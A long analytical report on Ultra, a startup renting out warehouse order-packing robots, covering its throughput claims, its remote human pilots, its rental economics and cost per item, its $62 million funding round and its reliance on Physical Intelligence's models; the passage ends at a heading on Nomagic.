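The robots probably did not slow down between 2025 and 2026. Schwartz told The Next Next that they had "recently" hit about 200 an hour, which sounds like a peak, while the chart more likely shows an average over ordinary orders. One of his customers at the time had robots packing the same bulk product all day. He said the rate depended on whether an order had one item or several, and on whether the items were small and easy to grasp or large and floppy. The robots also worked alongside other packing hardware, which he did not describe.

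Packages and items are also different units, and Ultra's recent figures are for items. Suppose a robot needs 8 seconds to grasp an item and place it in the bag, and another 16 to seal and label the bag. It packs a single-item order every 24 seconds, or 150 orders and 150 items an hour. A three-item order takes 40 seconds, so the robot packs only 90 orders an hour but 270 items. A warehouse manager who wants to know how many packages will be ready when the truck comes needs the hourly rate for orders.

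The daily figure is easier to reconcile with the hourly one. At 150 items an hour, 1,000 items take six hours and forty minutes, so "up to 1,000" describes a good single shift with some time for waiting. A robot working around the clock at that speed would pack 3,600, so 1,000 can't be its limit. But a robot can pack only the orders that workers bring to it, and many stations won't have 3,600 a day.

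These results don't show how the robots compare with people. In 2025, Schwartz called their speed "subhuman" but not far behind, and Ultra has not published a comparison with a human packer since. It is also unclear whether the hourly rates include orders that people rescued. A customer would want to count those orders because the parcels get packed, but including them would make the model look faster than it is on its own.

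### Half a million orders

When Ultra announced its funding on 9 October 2026, it said its robots had packed more than half a million orders. Roberts, who seems to have been the first to publish the figure, attributed it to the company early that morning. Bipsiq's *Ultra Robotics Raises $50 Million in Series A Led by Framework Ventures* (2026), published about an hour later, did the same. Four days later, Nexithon Technologies' *Ultra's $62M Bet* (2026) stated the figure as fact and added that the robots were working in New York, Georgia, New Jersey and Texas. These reports all rely on Ultra, so they are not independent evidence for the figure. No customer has confirmed any part of the total.

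Half a million sounds like a lot of parcels, and for a company of Ultra's age it is a respectable number. It is also a small amount of work for robots that can each pack 1,000 items a day. If every order had one item,

500,000 orders ÷ 1,000 orders per robot per day = 500 robot-days

Two robots could do that in 250 working days, and ten could do it in 50. Ultra had robots at customers' sites by the end of 2024. Spread evenly over the time since then, the work amounts to less than one robot working at the full rate every day.

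The real fleet was certainly larger than that, so its robots must have averaged well under 1,000 orders a day, or most of them had started recently. Both are likely. Orders with two items each would double the work to 1,000 robot-days. Ten robots packing 300 single-item orders a day, five days a week, would need about 33 weeks to pack half a million. The order total does rule out a large fleet that had been busy for long, because 200 robots at the full rate would have packed that many in two and a half days.

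In February, Ultra described its U.S. robot fleet as "scaling toward hundreds of deployments", which suggests it had fewer than that at the time. The company has not published the number of robots, so nobody can turn the total into a rate per robot.

### How a remote pilot takes over

In the February post, Ultra mentions a "remote intervention team" that steps in when the model fails. The company calls these people pilots. In its "Robot Pilot" vacancy on Y Combinator's jobs site, Ultra wanted people who could operate robots in virtual reality "for extended sessions", and listed experience in gaming, simulation and athletics as a strong plus. The salary was $65,000 to $90,000 a year, plus shares.

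A robot might try three times to open a plastic bag and close its gripper on air each time. A pilot then puts on a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras and moves the arm with a pair of hand controllers. The software converts each hand position into angles for all the arm's joints, a calculation called inverse kinematics. In the vacancy, Ultra lists its own software for this as part of its technology, along with work on keeping delays short. Delay matters because a pilot who sees the bag half a second late will tend to overshoot. Once the bag is open and the shirt is inside, the pilot hands control back to the network.

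The computer can record the pilot's corrections like any other demonstration, and they go into the training data for the next version of the model. They supply examples of recovery that skilled demonstrations tend to lack, such as what to do with a bag that has folded over on itself. Engineers need to leave out the seconds just before the takeover or label them as bad, as Amin and colleagues did with π∗0.6, because a network that imitates them would learn to repeat the mistake.

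Ten robots that each need 17 minutes of help per shift produce nearly three hours of correction data a day. At that rate, they would take two days to produce the five hours of data used to fine-tune π0 for the simplest jobs, and about seven weeks to produce the 100 hours used for the hardest. If the robots improved to 99 per cent autonomy, the same ten would produce only 48 minutes a day, though those minutes would on average cover rarer problems.

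Besides rescuing robots, the pilots help Ultra's sales and service teams try out new tasks for customers. In a job ad for a laboratory manager, Ultra mentions a remote team that pilots robots to collect data. In another, for a virtual-reality developer, it calls teleoperation "key to our automation strategy".

Some product directories leave out the human help. *OP1*, There's AI For That's listing for Ultra's current robot, gives its autonomy level as "Fully autonomous". That is wrong, because Ultra employs pilots to take over the robot remotely. A buyer who believed the listing would have no reason to ask what happens when the internet connection fails and no pilot can reach the robot.

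### How many robots one pilot can cover

The business depends heavily on how many robots can share a pilot. If 96.4 per cent is a share of time, each robot needs 17.3 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. One pilot could then cover at most 27 robots, which would need 467 of the shift's 480 minutes, and only if their calls for help never overlapped.

Calls do overlap. With ten robots that need help independently of one another, the chance that at a given moment none of them needs it is 0.964¹⁰, or 69.3 per cent. The chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.036 × 0.964⁹, or 25.9 per cent. That leaves

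100 − 69.3 − 25.9 = 4.8 per cent

of the time when two or more need help at once. With a single pilot, at least one robot would then be standing still. It comes to about 23 minutes per shift across all ten robots, which most warehouses could live with. With 27 robots, the same calculation gives 25 per cent, and the queue would soon become a nuisance.

Larger teams of remote pilots are more efficient because one warehouse can be busy while another is quiet. A hundred robots need 3.6 pilots on average. If seven pilots covered them, or about 14 robots each, there would be too few pilots only about 2.8 per cent of the time, and the robots would wait less than if one pilot covered ten. Remote pilots have this advantage because a worker on the warehouse floor can only help the robots in that building.

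The calculation relies on assumptions that favor Ultra. It assumes that a pilot can switch between robots instantly and work all shift without a break. It also assumes that robots run into problems independently, but a client's new packaging could cause problems for every robot that handles it on the same morning. Finally, it assumes that a robot calls for help when it is stuck. Ultra has not explained who or what notices a problem, and if a pilot has to watch the cameras to catch a wrong item going into a bag, one person can follow perhaps a few robots.

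### Pilots at new customers' sites

By August 2026, Ultra was looking for someone to run the whole pilot operation. According to its *Pilot Operations Lead* listing on the jobs site Zero G Talent, the company planned to grow from dozens of pilots to hundreds within a year, with a budget of several million dollars. Some pilots work for outside contractors. Ultra asked for experience with teams abroad and counted Spanish as a plus, so it probably expects many of the new pilots to work from Latin America.

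Two dozen pilots is a lot for robots that need help 3.6 per cent of the time. With eight on duty in each of three shifts and one pilot for every ten robots, they could cover 80 robots. At the advertised maximum rate, 80 robots would pack half a million single-item orders in about six days. Ultra therefore had many more pilots than it needed for rescues alone, unless its robots were packing far below that rate or nearly all of them had arrived in the previous few weeks.

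In its description of the job, Ultra wrote that pilots deliver "immediate value to customers the moment we deploy", and that the new manager would train and certify pilots before each deployment, then introduce the AI one customer at a time. It sounds as though people do much of the packing through the robot when it first arrives at a site, and the network takes over as it learns. That would explain why the "Robot Pilot" vacancy requires long sessions, even though a rescue should take only about a minute. Ultra has not confirmed this or said what share of its half a million orders the pilots packed.

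If that reading is right, the arrangement helps a 3PL that can't find enough packers, because its orders go out from the first day and the pilots don't have to live near the warehouse or stand at a bench for eight hours. It also lets Ultra gather training data before the model is good enough to earn money.

Ultra pays for the pilots until the network takes over. At the advertised salaries, a pilot who drives one robot all shift costs $65,000 to $90,000 a year before benefits and equipment, or $6,500 to $9,000 per robot if the pilot covers ten. Contractors abroad would presumably cost less, but each would still have to cover many robots for the labour saving to be large. Growth makes it harder to share pilots for a while, because every new customer may start with a robot that needs its own pilot.

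## The OP1 robot and what it costs to rent

Ultra now rents out the OP1 Operator, which There's An AI For That lists as released on 15 April 2026. It has two arms and no legs. Deutscher compares it to a humanoid robot attached to the end of a traditional robotic arm. The large arm presumably provides most of the reach, while the two smaller arms handle the goods with grippers shaped like forklift prongs.

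The robot stands on a flat base with unpowered wheels. Workers roll it to a station, lock the wheels so it can't tip over, and connect power and network cables. Ultra says this takes a few hours.

| | OP1, according to There's An AI For That |
|---|---|
| Floor space | 5 × 5 feet |
| Work area | 10 × 10 feet |
| Highest reach | 10 feet |
| Payload | 10 pounds (4.5 kg) |
| Power | 120-volt socket, up to 10 amps |
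| Network | Dedicated connection, 10 megabits a second |

This list comes from a directory, which also wrongly describes the robot as fully autonomous. Nexithon Technologies gives the same dimensions but puts the payload at 10 pounds per arm, which might allow 20 pounds for a box that both arms lift together. A customer with heavy products would need to ask Ultra which payload figure is right.

At 120 volts and 10 amps, the robot draws at most 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. Running at that peak for a full month of single shifts (173 hours) would use 208 kilowatt-hours, which costs around $30 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The network connection can carry a few compressed video streams, which a remote pilot needs.

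Humanoid.Guide's *Operator (OP1)*, a directory page marked "Not Verified", has more detail but is less reliable. It lists a top speed of 3 km/h and a battery life of two hours, although the robot has no drive motor and runs on wall power. It also lists a price of $80,000 and describes the robot as safe with humans, but these entries may also be unreliable.

### Packing, sorting and kitting

A worker brings the robot bins that each hold the items for one order, and the robot does the rest of the packing, up to the shipping label. The other packing hardware that Schwartz mentioned to The Next Next may have included bagging machines, which feed bags from a roll, blow each one open and seal it after loading. With such a machine, the robot wouldn't have to open a limp bag, which is one of the hardest steps for a two-pronged gripper.

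Sorting comes earlier, when a mixed shipment arrives. The robot takes items from the container one at a time, identifies each and puts it in the bin for that kind of item until the container is empty. All the bins have to be within reach, so the 10-foot height helps by allowing them to be stacked on shelves. Mistakes can be expensive because if the robot drops a medium shirt into the bin for large ones, nobody may notice until a customer receives the wrong size.

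In kitting, the robot takes items from different bins, such as a phone case and a T-shirt, and puts them together for one order. It can then pack them itself if the stock and the packing materials both fit inside its work area. That is easy to arrange for a subscription box with the same five products in every parcel, but a shop with 3,000 products would still need people or other machines to bring the right ones.

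In their 2024 launch post on Y Combinator's site, the founders also promised help with returned goods, and Humanoid.Guide still lists returns among the OP1's jobs. Part of that work is physically similar to sorting, but someone also has to judge whether a returned shirt is clean enough to sell again.

### What the robot can't do

A 10-pound limit allows for most clothing, cosmetics and phone accessories. It rules out most large bags of pet food and a case of wine, which weighs 35 pounds or more. It can also cause trouble with orders of light items. The robot can place twelve one-pound jars in a box one at a time, but it can't lift the full box with one arm.

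The prongs suit boxes and folded garments, which they can pinch or slide under. They are probably poorly suited to tying a ribbon, wrapping a glass in tissue paper or taking a single card from a stack. Schwartz said in 2025 that robot hands in general lacked the finesse to use small tools or reach into awkward gaps. A brand that cares a lot about how its parcels look when opened may therefore still want a person to pack them.

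The OP1 can't move itself, so a worker, a conveyor or a mobile robot has to bring it carts of orders, and the finished parcels have to be taken away. At 150 single-item orders an hour, a cart of 30 order bins lasts 12 minutes. Running the robot overnight is useful only if the carts keep coming. Some competing robots can drive or walk to the next job, but they need a motorised base or legs, and usually a battery.

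### Safety near people

People walk up to the robot every few minutes, so it matters whether its arms can hurt them. Humanoid.Guide lists "Yes" under "Safe with humans" but names no certificate, standard or testing body. Deutscher's and Roberts's articles on the company don't mention a certificate either. The entry is best treated as an unsupported claim, although Ultra may have a certificate it hasn't publicised.

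Earlier industrial robots are typically so large and fast that factories have to fence them off from workers (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Warehouses have also fenced off some mobile robots. Fortune (2019) described an Amazon building in Connecticut where robots carried shelves behind a chain-link fence, and one employee's job was to go in among them. The main alternatives to a fence are to limit the arm's speed and force so that a collision is unlikely to injure anyone, or to fit a scanner that stops the arm when a person comes close. With a robot like the OP1, this protection should not depend on the neural network, because nobody can predict exactly how the network will move the arm in an unfamiliar situation.

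The choice between a fence and a scanner also affects the economics. Placing the robot at an existing workstation is a large part of Ultra's pitch, and a fence makes that harder and takes up floor space. A scanner reduces the robot's working time. If the robot stops for 30 seconds every 12 minutes while someone changes a cart, it loses about 4 per cent of its shift.

### The fees and who pays for idle time

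Customers pay an integration fee for installation and then a monthly fee that covers the hardware and software support, according to Roberts. Schwartz told Roberts that this pricing model had brought in significant revenue because customers don't need a large sum up front, and that demand had allowed Ultra to raise its prices. He gave no figures for the revenue or the price increases.

Ultra's integration fee is a little odd, since the company describes its robots as "zero integration" in its Y Combinator profile, meaning that installation takes hours instead of weeks. Rolling the robot into place may well take only hours, but Ultra still has to connect it to the warehouse's software and prepare its model for the customer's products. If pilots do much of the packing at first, the fee may also help pay for them.

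Ultra and its customers share the risk of a robot sitting idle, although Nexithon Technologies attributes it to Ultra. Because the monthly fee is flat, a customer that runs out of orders in February still pays the same as in December. Ultra loses revenue later if the customer decides that the robot wasn't worth the money and returns it. Sankar (2026) makes this point in *Agility Robotics* about a rival with the same kind of pricing: how much a customer uses the robot doesn't affect revenue during the contract, but it affects whether the customer renews.

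Customers would normally want a refund for days when a robot is broken, but Ultra hasn't said whether its contracts include one. It also hasn't said how long customers have to commit for.

Humanoid.Guide lists the OP1 at $80,000, the only price available. That seems to be a purchase price, but Ultra rents the robot out. Spread over five years, $80,000 would come to $1,333 a month before adding any support, pilots or profit, so it gives little idea of the rent.

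Agility Robotics provides a better comparison. Its humanoid robot, Digit, mostly carries plastic bins around warehouses and factories. The company began trading on Nasdaq on 5 November 2026, as Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*, reports, and had to disclose its expected prices beforehand. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, sets them out:

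| Digit v5 | Rent | Buy |
|---|---|---|
| Up front | $25,000 deployment fee | $200,000 plus $20,000 deployment fee |
| Recurring | $8,500 a month | $36,000 a year for software and maintenance |
| Total over five years | $535,000 | $400,000 |

Renting costs a third more over five years. In return, the customer avoids the large upfront payment and can give up the robot if it disappoints. These prices are illustrative, and Agility's largest customer will effectively pay less. According to Sankar, that customer's order for 1,000 robots includes warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares, and the customer receives more warrants as more robots enter service.

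### Cost per item

In 2025, Schwartz told The Next Next that Ultra aimed to charge about as much as a single-shift worker costs. The customer could then run the robot for longer and get the extra hours free. To compare this with a human packer, one needs the cost of each item:

cost per item = (monthly fee + monthly share of the integration fee) ÷ (items per hour × working hours per month)

This example uses assumed numbers and leaves out the integration fee. The robot costs $5,200 a month and packs 150 items an hour. One shift, five days a week, comes to 173 hours a month, so packing an item costs $5,200 ÷ (150 × 173) = $0.20. With two shifts, the same monthly fee covers twice as many items, so the cost falls to $0.10 each. A person who costs $30 an hour and packs 250 items an hour costs $0.12 per item.

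Those numbers follow Schwartz's aim, since $30 times 173 hours is about $5,200. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) reports that $30 is Agility's benchmark for an hour of human labour with all extras. That looks somewhat high for a warehouse. Sankar uses official US wage data for May 2025, which put the median for hand labourers and material movers at $18.38 an hour. Adding payroll taxes and benefits, or a staffing agency's markup, he gets roughly $24 to $28. That group is broader than packers, but the figure is close enough to use. At $26 an hour, a single-shift worker costs about $4,500 a month, which would be Ultra's fee.

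| Monthly cost of the robot | One shift | Two shifts | Human packer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,200 (assumed) | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.12 at $30 an hour |
| $4,500 (from Sankar's wage range) | $0.17 | $0.09 | $0.10 at $26 an hour |
| $8,500 (Agility's rent, for comparison) | $0.33 | $0.16 | $0.10 at $26 an hour |

The lower wage makes both the robot and the person cheaper, but it doesn't change how long the robot has to work to catch up. If the monthly fee is 173 hours of a worker's pay, *w*, then the robot's cost per item over *h* hours at *r* items an hour is 173*w* ÷ (*rh*). The person's is *w* ÷ *q*, where *q* is the number of items the person packs in an hour. The two are equal when

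*h* = 173 × *q* ÷ *r*

and the wage has dropped out. With *q* = 250 and *r* = 150, the robot breaks even at about 288 hours a month, or 1.7 shifts. In other words, a robot that costs as much as one worker has to pack as much as one worker, and if it is slower it needs longer days.

The comparison therefore depends most on the human packing rate, which also has the least evidence behind it. A rate of 250 items an hour means one every 14 seconds for a whole shift, which is believable for small identical products but fast for mixed orders. Schwartz's 2025 figure was about 200 packages an hour for robots that were still slower than people, so people would pack more than 200 an hour on the same kind of work. If harder orders halve both rates, the ratio and the break-even point stay the same.

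Ultra advertises up to 1,000 items a day, whereas a person packing 250 an hour finishes 2,000 in an eight-hour shift. At 1,000 items a day, a $4,500 robot costs $0.21 per item however many hours it runs, about twice as much as the person. The two would cost the same at that volume if the person averaged only 125 items an hour. People may pack that slowly in some warehouses, but Ultra hasn't published a comparison from any of its customers' sites.

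The launch post in 2024 described Ultra's robots as more cost-effective than human labour, before the company had put one in a customer's warehouse. On these numbers, that is true for a busy site with two shifts, but it is true for a site with one shift only if the people there pack no faster than the robot.

### Integration fees, downtime and quiet months

If Ultra's integration fee were $25,000, like Agility's, and the customer kept the robot for three years, the fee would add $694 a month and bring the $4,500 robot to $5,194. The break-even point would rise from 288 hours to about 333, which is nearly two full shifts. If the customer returned the robot after one year, the fee would come to $2,083 a month, and each item would cost $0.13 even with two shifts.

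Downtime has a similar effect. A robot that is down for a tenth of its two shifts packs a tenth fewer items for the same fee, so the cost of the $5,194 robot rises from $0.10 to $0.11 an item, which is more than the $26-an-hour packer costs. The customer's staff time also adds to the cost. If a worker spends 20 minutes per shift clearing jams and loading rolls of bags, that is nearly $9 of labour, or 0.7 cents an item.

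A second shift also helps only if there are enough orders to fill it, and a warehouse that ships 1,000 items a day doesn't have them. When orders fall after Christmas, the manager can hire fewer agency workers but can't rent part of a robot. In his analysis of Agility, Sankar describes a similar customer that pays for three years, runs a single shift in the quiet months, and then leaves.

Even when everything goes well, the saving is small. Working two full shifts, the robot packs about 51,900 items a month. Paying people $26 an hour for the same work would cost $5,400, so the customer saves $900 a month before the integration fee and about $200 after it. Hardly anyone would reorganise a packing line for that. The robot makes more sense for a 3PL that can't find enough workers to fill its shifts and would otherwise have orders miss the truck. Beer, who invests in robotics companies, argues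 that such a buyer compares the robot with an empty shift rather than a wage.

Other companies promise much larger savings. Sacra's *Kevin Gibbon, CEO of Cytronic, on physical AI for ecommerce* describes the labour cost of an order falling from $2–$5 to roughly $0.30. That claim comes from a company selling the equipment and covers the whole warehouse process, including fetching the goods. Packing a single item at 250 an hour accounts for only about ten cents of the labour cost.

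### What Ultra earns from each robot

Longer hours help the customer but are expensive for Ultra, because pilots have to be available whenever the robot runs. The salary range in Ultra's job posting for pilots has a midpoint of $77,500 a year, or about $6,460 a month. If one pilot covers ten robots, pilot time costs Ultra about $646 a month per robot for each shift.

Ultra's other costs are unknown, so this example uses figures from other sources. Taking Humanoid.Guide's $80,000 as the hardware cost and spreading it over five years gives $1,333 a month. Servicing adds $1,250 a month, based on Sankar's figure of $15,000 a year for Digit. A monthly fee of $4,500 would then leave $1,917 for pilots and everything else.

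| Shifts per day | Customer's cost per item | Ultra's pilot cost per month | Left for Ultra per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.17 | $646 | $1,271 |
| 2 | $0.09 | $1,292 | $625 |
| 3 | $0.06 | $1,938 | −$21 |

The amounts are rough, but with other inputs Ultra would still earn the least from the customers who benefit most from a flat fee. Ultra can avoid this by charging more for extra shifts, hiring pilots in cheaper countries or needing fewer pilots. On one shift, it breaks even if each pilot covers at least 3.4 robots, but on three shifts each pilot must cover slightly more than ten. The example also leaves out the cost of engineers, sales staff and interest, and whatever Ultra pays Physical Intelligence for its models.

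Costs are much higher at a new site, where a pilot who drives a single robot all shift costs about $6,460 a month, well above the assumed fee. Three months of this would cost $17,400 more than normal coverage, which an integration fee of Agility's size would pay for. Six months would cost about $34,900 more, and Ultra would lose money on the customer for a long time afterward. Ultra's profits therefore depend more on how quickly a robot learns a new site than on small gains in its speed.

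The price rise that Schwartz mentioned would help Ultra. An extra $500 a month would raise its surplus on a single-shift robot by 39 per cent, from $1,271 to $1,771. It would also raise the customer's break-even point by 11 per cent, to about 320 hours, excluding the integration fee. A customer who accepts that is probably short of workers or packs fewer than 250 items an hour by hand.

### Effects on packers' jobs

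Schwartz said that no customer had replaced a worker with a robot, but that packing would probably lose some jobs in the long run. Ultra had only a few robots in use at the time, so there had been little chance for one to replace a worker, and no customer has publicly confirmed his claim that none did. Schwartz, who has packed orders himself, called the work exhausting and said that society should do more to retrain people for jobs that robots can't do.

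The cost comparison is a reason to expect those losses once customers stop growing, because a robot saves money only if the warehouse pays for fewer hours of human packing than it otherwise would. At the assumed rates, ten robots working two shifts pack as much as twelve people. The robots need about two pilots, who may live in another country, and some help from the people who bring the carts.

There is little independent evidence on warehouses, and the reporting on Amazon is mixed. In 2019, Fortune found that workers once expected to lose their jobs to robots were working beside them, but with new problems, including injuries and unease about being near self-steering half-ton machines. Amazon was growing very quickly at the time, which can hide a fall in the number of workers needed per parcel. In 2024, Fortune reported that Amazon's newer robots were expected to cut the cost of serving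 customers by 25 per cent, and thought the business case for replacing some labour was clear. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon's robotics arm, rejected the idea of people against machines and said he had no wish to run warehouses without people. Neither article is a study of employment, and both are mainly about robots that move goods rather than pack them.

Investors are often more direct than robot makers about robots replacing workers. Beer estimates the market for rented robots from the share of the wage bill they could replace, and expects that share to grow as robots get cheaper. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that robots only add to a workforce.

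Job losses in packing could also be hard to see. Many packers are temporary workers, and turnover is high, so a warehouse can shrink its packing team by not replacing people who leave or by asking its staffing agency for fewer workers. A customer could do this for years and still truthfully say that it had never replaced an employee with a robot. Paid packing hours per thousand orders would be a better measure, but neither Ultra nor its customers have published that figure.

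## The $62 million raise and competing investments in robots

A company that rents out robots has to pay for each one long before the rental fees cover its cost, so it needs more money at the start than a company that sells them. Ultra met this need with the funding it announced on 9 October 2026, but not all of the $62 million was new.

Framework Ventures, a San Francisco investment firm, led the $50 million Series A, and Y Combinator also took part, according to Roberts. The other $12 million came from the seed round, which Y Combinator and NextView Ventures led. Roberts doesn't say when that round took place, but Schwartz told The Next Next that Ultra raised its seed money in September 2024. If so, the seed money, about a fifth of the total, was two years old, and Ultra had presumably spent much of it.

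An investor directory, vcbacked.co's *NextView Ventures's Robotics Portfolio*, lists a pre-seed round of only $500,000 in the same month. That is the standard amount Y Combinator invests in each company it accepts, so the directory probably includes that money and omits the rest. The seed round may also have come in stages, since startups leaving Y Combinator often sign up investors one at a time over several months and later describe the total as a single round.

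### Valuation, revenue and fleet size

Ultra did not disclose its valuation. Series A investors often buy about a fifth of a company, which for $50 million would value Ultra at $250 million including the new money. The valuation would be $333 million if they bought 15 per cent and $200 million if they bought 25 per cent.

Ultra has not published its revenue or fleet size either. According to an undated Ultra job advertisement, Y Combinator's *Senior Mechatronics Engineer*, the company planned to reach its hundreds of deployments over the following couple of years.

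Deutscher reports that the new money will go toward engineering and getting more robots into use, but gives no breakdown. Under the assumptions in the earlier cost example, 300 robots at $80,000 each would cost $24 million, almost half of the Series A. A robot on one shift would bring in about $2,600 a month after the cost of servicing and pilots ($4,500 − $1,250 − $646), so Ultra would need 31 months to earn back the hardware cost.

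Those 300 robots would bring in $16.2 million a year in rent. A valuation of $250 million would be about 15 times that revenue, and Ultra was still working toward a fleet of that size in February. That multiple isn't unusual for a fast-growing startup, but it means a few hundred robots packing orders on one shift would not be enough to make this a good investment.

### Framework Ventures

Framework became known for investing in cryptocurrency. According to Weiss (2026), in *Framework Ventures raises $400 million for fourth fund*, it launched in 2019 and was an early backer of Aave, a system for lending crypto, and Chainlink, a network that supplies data to blockchains. It raised $100 million for its second fund in 2021 and $400 million for its third in 2022. It managed $1.28 billion in December 2025.

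The fourth fund, which Framework announced in June 2026, is for what its founders call frontier technology, meaning AI, robotics and energy as well as crypto. Its other investments outside crypto include Mecka AI, a robotics data startup, and a stake in the mortgage company Better.com. Co-founder Michael Anderson said Framework was following the founders it knew into new fields. Other crypto investors have made the same move. Weiss points out that crypto prices had fallen for months while AI companies' valuations kept rising.

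If Ultra's money came from the fourth fund and Framework supplied all of it, Ultra would take up an eighth of the fund. The true share is smaller because Y Combinator took part, but it is still a serious commitment. An investor of that size would normally check contracts, revenue and the robots' performance before agreeing, and outsiders can't see that information. The investment is therefore some evidence that Ultra's private numbers looked good. It would be stronger evidence if it came from a firm with a long record in warehouse machinery, since Framework's best-known successes are in software.

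Y Combinator's decision to invest again is also some evidence in Ultra's favor, because it had two years to watch the company. Roberts doesn't name NextView Ventures among the Series A investors. If NextView did stay out, that wouldn't be a bad sign, because its partner Lee Hower concentrates on seed investments.

### The partnership with Physical Intelligence

On the day of the raise, Ultra also announced what Roberts describes as a deeper partnership with Physical Intelligence. The two companies had already been working together, and Physical Intelligence had published their joint results in February. Roberts doesn't explain what changed in October. Neither company has published a price, the length of the agreement, any exclusive rights, or what Physical Intelligence may do with Ultra's recordings.

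In return for its models, Physical Intelligence gets recordings of real work outside a laboratory. This is a very good deal at first for a company of Ultra's size. Physical Intelligence released roughly one major model every six months from October 2024 to April 2026. In March 2026 it also described a memory system for tasks that take more than ten minutes. Memory could help at a packing station, where a robot may need to know which items are already in a bag it can't see into. Ultra could hardly fund both this research and a fleet of robots with a $50 million round.

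Physical Intelligence has far more money. Roberts puts its valuation at $5.6 billion, but that figure was already old. Sacra, which researches private companies, dates it to November 2025 in its profile of the company. Physical Intelligence raised money at a valuation of $11.5 billion earlier in 2026. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relays a Bloomberg report that by late October the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of about $20 billion. No deal had been announced by then, so the $20 billion valuation was still under discussion.

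### A supplier with no revenue

Bloomberg's sources also said that Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet. If they are right, Ultra has paid the company little or no money for its models and has presumably provided data instead. Ultra's costs will therefore rise once Physical Intelligence starts to charge, and any profit Ultra makes per robot today would be smaller if it were paying for the models.

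Sacra says the October announcement set no standard price per robot. If the price were $500 a month, Ultra would lose 39 per cent of the $1,271 a month it had left from a robot on one shift in the earlier example. That fee would still be modest for Physical Intelligence, which would need to collect it on about 167,000 robots to earn $1 billion a year, a twentieth of its possible valuation. There may be that many robots one day, but until then its investors have a reason to want higher fees.

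Ultra's negotiating position could also weaken. Its warehouse recordings are most valuable to Physical Intelligence when few other companies have robots doing paid work. Roberts writes that many other robot makers already use the software. As more of them send in recordings, each company's recordings matter less, and Ultra may have to pay more of its bill in money.

### The models become available to others

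Four days after the raise, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service for outside developers. Companies join a waiting list, upload recordings from their own robots, and have the models fine-tuned on computers that Physical Intelligence runs. Their robots then use the fine-tuned model over the internet. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the service lets companies avoid building the computing infrastructure and data pipelines that fine-tuning otherwise requires.

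This makes it easier to compete with Ultra. A new company could get a fine-tuned model without hiring a machine-learning team if it had two robot arms, a warehouse operator willing to try them and some teleoperated demonstrations.

Packing orders takes more than a model, however. In the same announcement, Physical Intelligence wrote that warehouse automation is one of several fields that each require "an entire company". It has an interest in reassuring its partners that it won't compete with them, but Ultra's work supports the point. Someone has to connect the robot to the warehouse's software, keep it safe near people, repair it, and have a pilot ready when a bag folds over on itself. Ultra has been doing this since late 2024. A competitor that starts now would have to learn most of it through mistakes that affect its first customers.

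Ultra's own recordings are a less certain advantage. They are valuable as long as each new job needs many hours of demonstrations. If later models can learn a client's procedure from a few spoken corrections, Ultra will save on pilots, but so will everyone else who uses the same models, and old recordings will matter less. Ultra would then have to rely mostly on its relationships with customers, the other advantage Schwartz named in 2025.

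Ultra has some alternatives if the price gets too high or the service stops. Physical Intelligence has released the weights of π0 and π0.5, so Ultra could fine-tune and run those models itself, but they would be less reliable. If the success rate fell from 96 to 92 per cent, for example, failures would double, and so would the pilots' work. Ultra could also switch to Skild AI, another supplier of software that helps robots learn. Dina reports that Skild was valued at $14 billion in January 2026 and said in September that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. Switching would mean fine-tuning a different model and testing it at every site, which is tedious but possible. Ultra's founders also trained their first network themselves, though it only had to pick things up.

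A lost connection could cause a faster failure. Ultra has not said whether its models run on a computer in the robot or on a remote one. If they run remotely, as in the new service, an outage at the supplier could stop robots in many warehouses at once, with far too few pilots to take over. For customers whose parcels have to be ready for a truck every afternoon, this risk may matter more than the monthly price.

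### Other robot rounds in 2026

Ultra's raise was fairly small by the standards of the year. Humanoid raised $152 million at a $1.35 billion valuation to bring human-like robots into factories (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Genesis AI raised $500 million at a $3.5 billion valuation for its Eno robot (Dina, 2026). Formic, which also rents out robots, raised $50 million to move factory robots beyond single tasks (Dina, 2026).

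| Company | Reported | Amount | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 21 July | $152 million | Human-like robots for factories |
| Ultra | 9 October | $50 million, plus $12 million seed | Stationary robots that pack orders |
| Formic | 23 October | $50 million | Rented robots for US factories |
| Genesis AI | 17 November | $500 million | Eno, a robot for which its maker sees no need of a head |

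Formic's business is the most similar to Ultra's. Its chief executive, Saman Farid, calls making a capable robot and making a productive one "two very different challenges". In Ultra's published results, a robot ran with 96.4 per cent autonomy on one shift. That shows the robot is capable, but a customer pays for orders packed over a year, including the weeks when products change or the robot is waiting for a part.

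Genesis AI's Series A was ten times the size of Ultra's, but the amounts are a poor guide to whose robots work better because the companies are paying for different things. A company that trains its own general-purpose models needs a lot of computing power and robot data before it has anything to rent out. Ultra gets its models from Physical Intelligence, whose funding therefore covers part of the cost of developing Ultra's robots' abilities.

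Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit, raised money differently, by merging with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a company that had sold shares to the public to buy a private business. The deal valued Agility at $2.5 billion, and Churchill's shareholders approved it on 2 November 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la SPAC de 2,5 milliards* (2026). That is nearly 1,400 times the $1.8 million in revenue that Crowe reported before the merger, so investors in Agility are paying almost entirely for robots it hasn't delivered yet. This comparison is possible because a listed company has to publish its revenue, whereas outsiders can't tell whether Ultra earns more or less than Agility.

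Customer orders are better evidence than investments, because a customer loses money if the robots don't work and gains little from a rising valuation. United Parcel Service planned to spend $120 million on 400 robots that unload trucks, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *UPS Buys Hundreds of Robots to Unload Trucks in Automation Push* (2025). That comes to $300,000 per robot. The order drew attention to Pickle Robot, a Massachusetts startup that had raised about $97 million since 2018, so the planned spending exceeded all the investment the company had received. Ultra has not announced an order close to this size.

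Unloading trucks is easier than packing, however, because the robot mostly handles closed, fairly rigid boxes and only has to move them from the trailer to a conveyor. A UPS-sized order for packing robots would therefore require solving a harder technical problem. It would also require a customer with many similar packing stations and $120 million to spend, and most 3PLs have neither.

### Nomagic, which develops its own models

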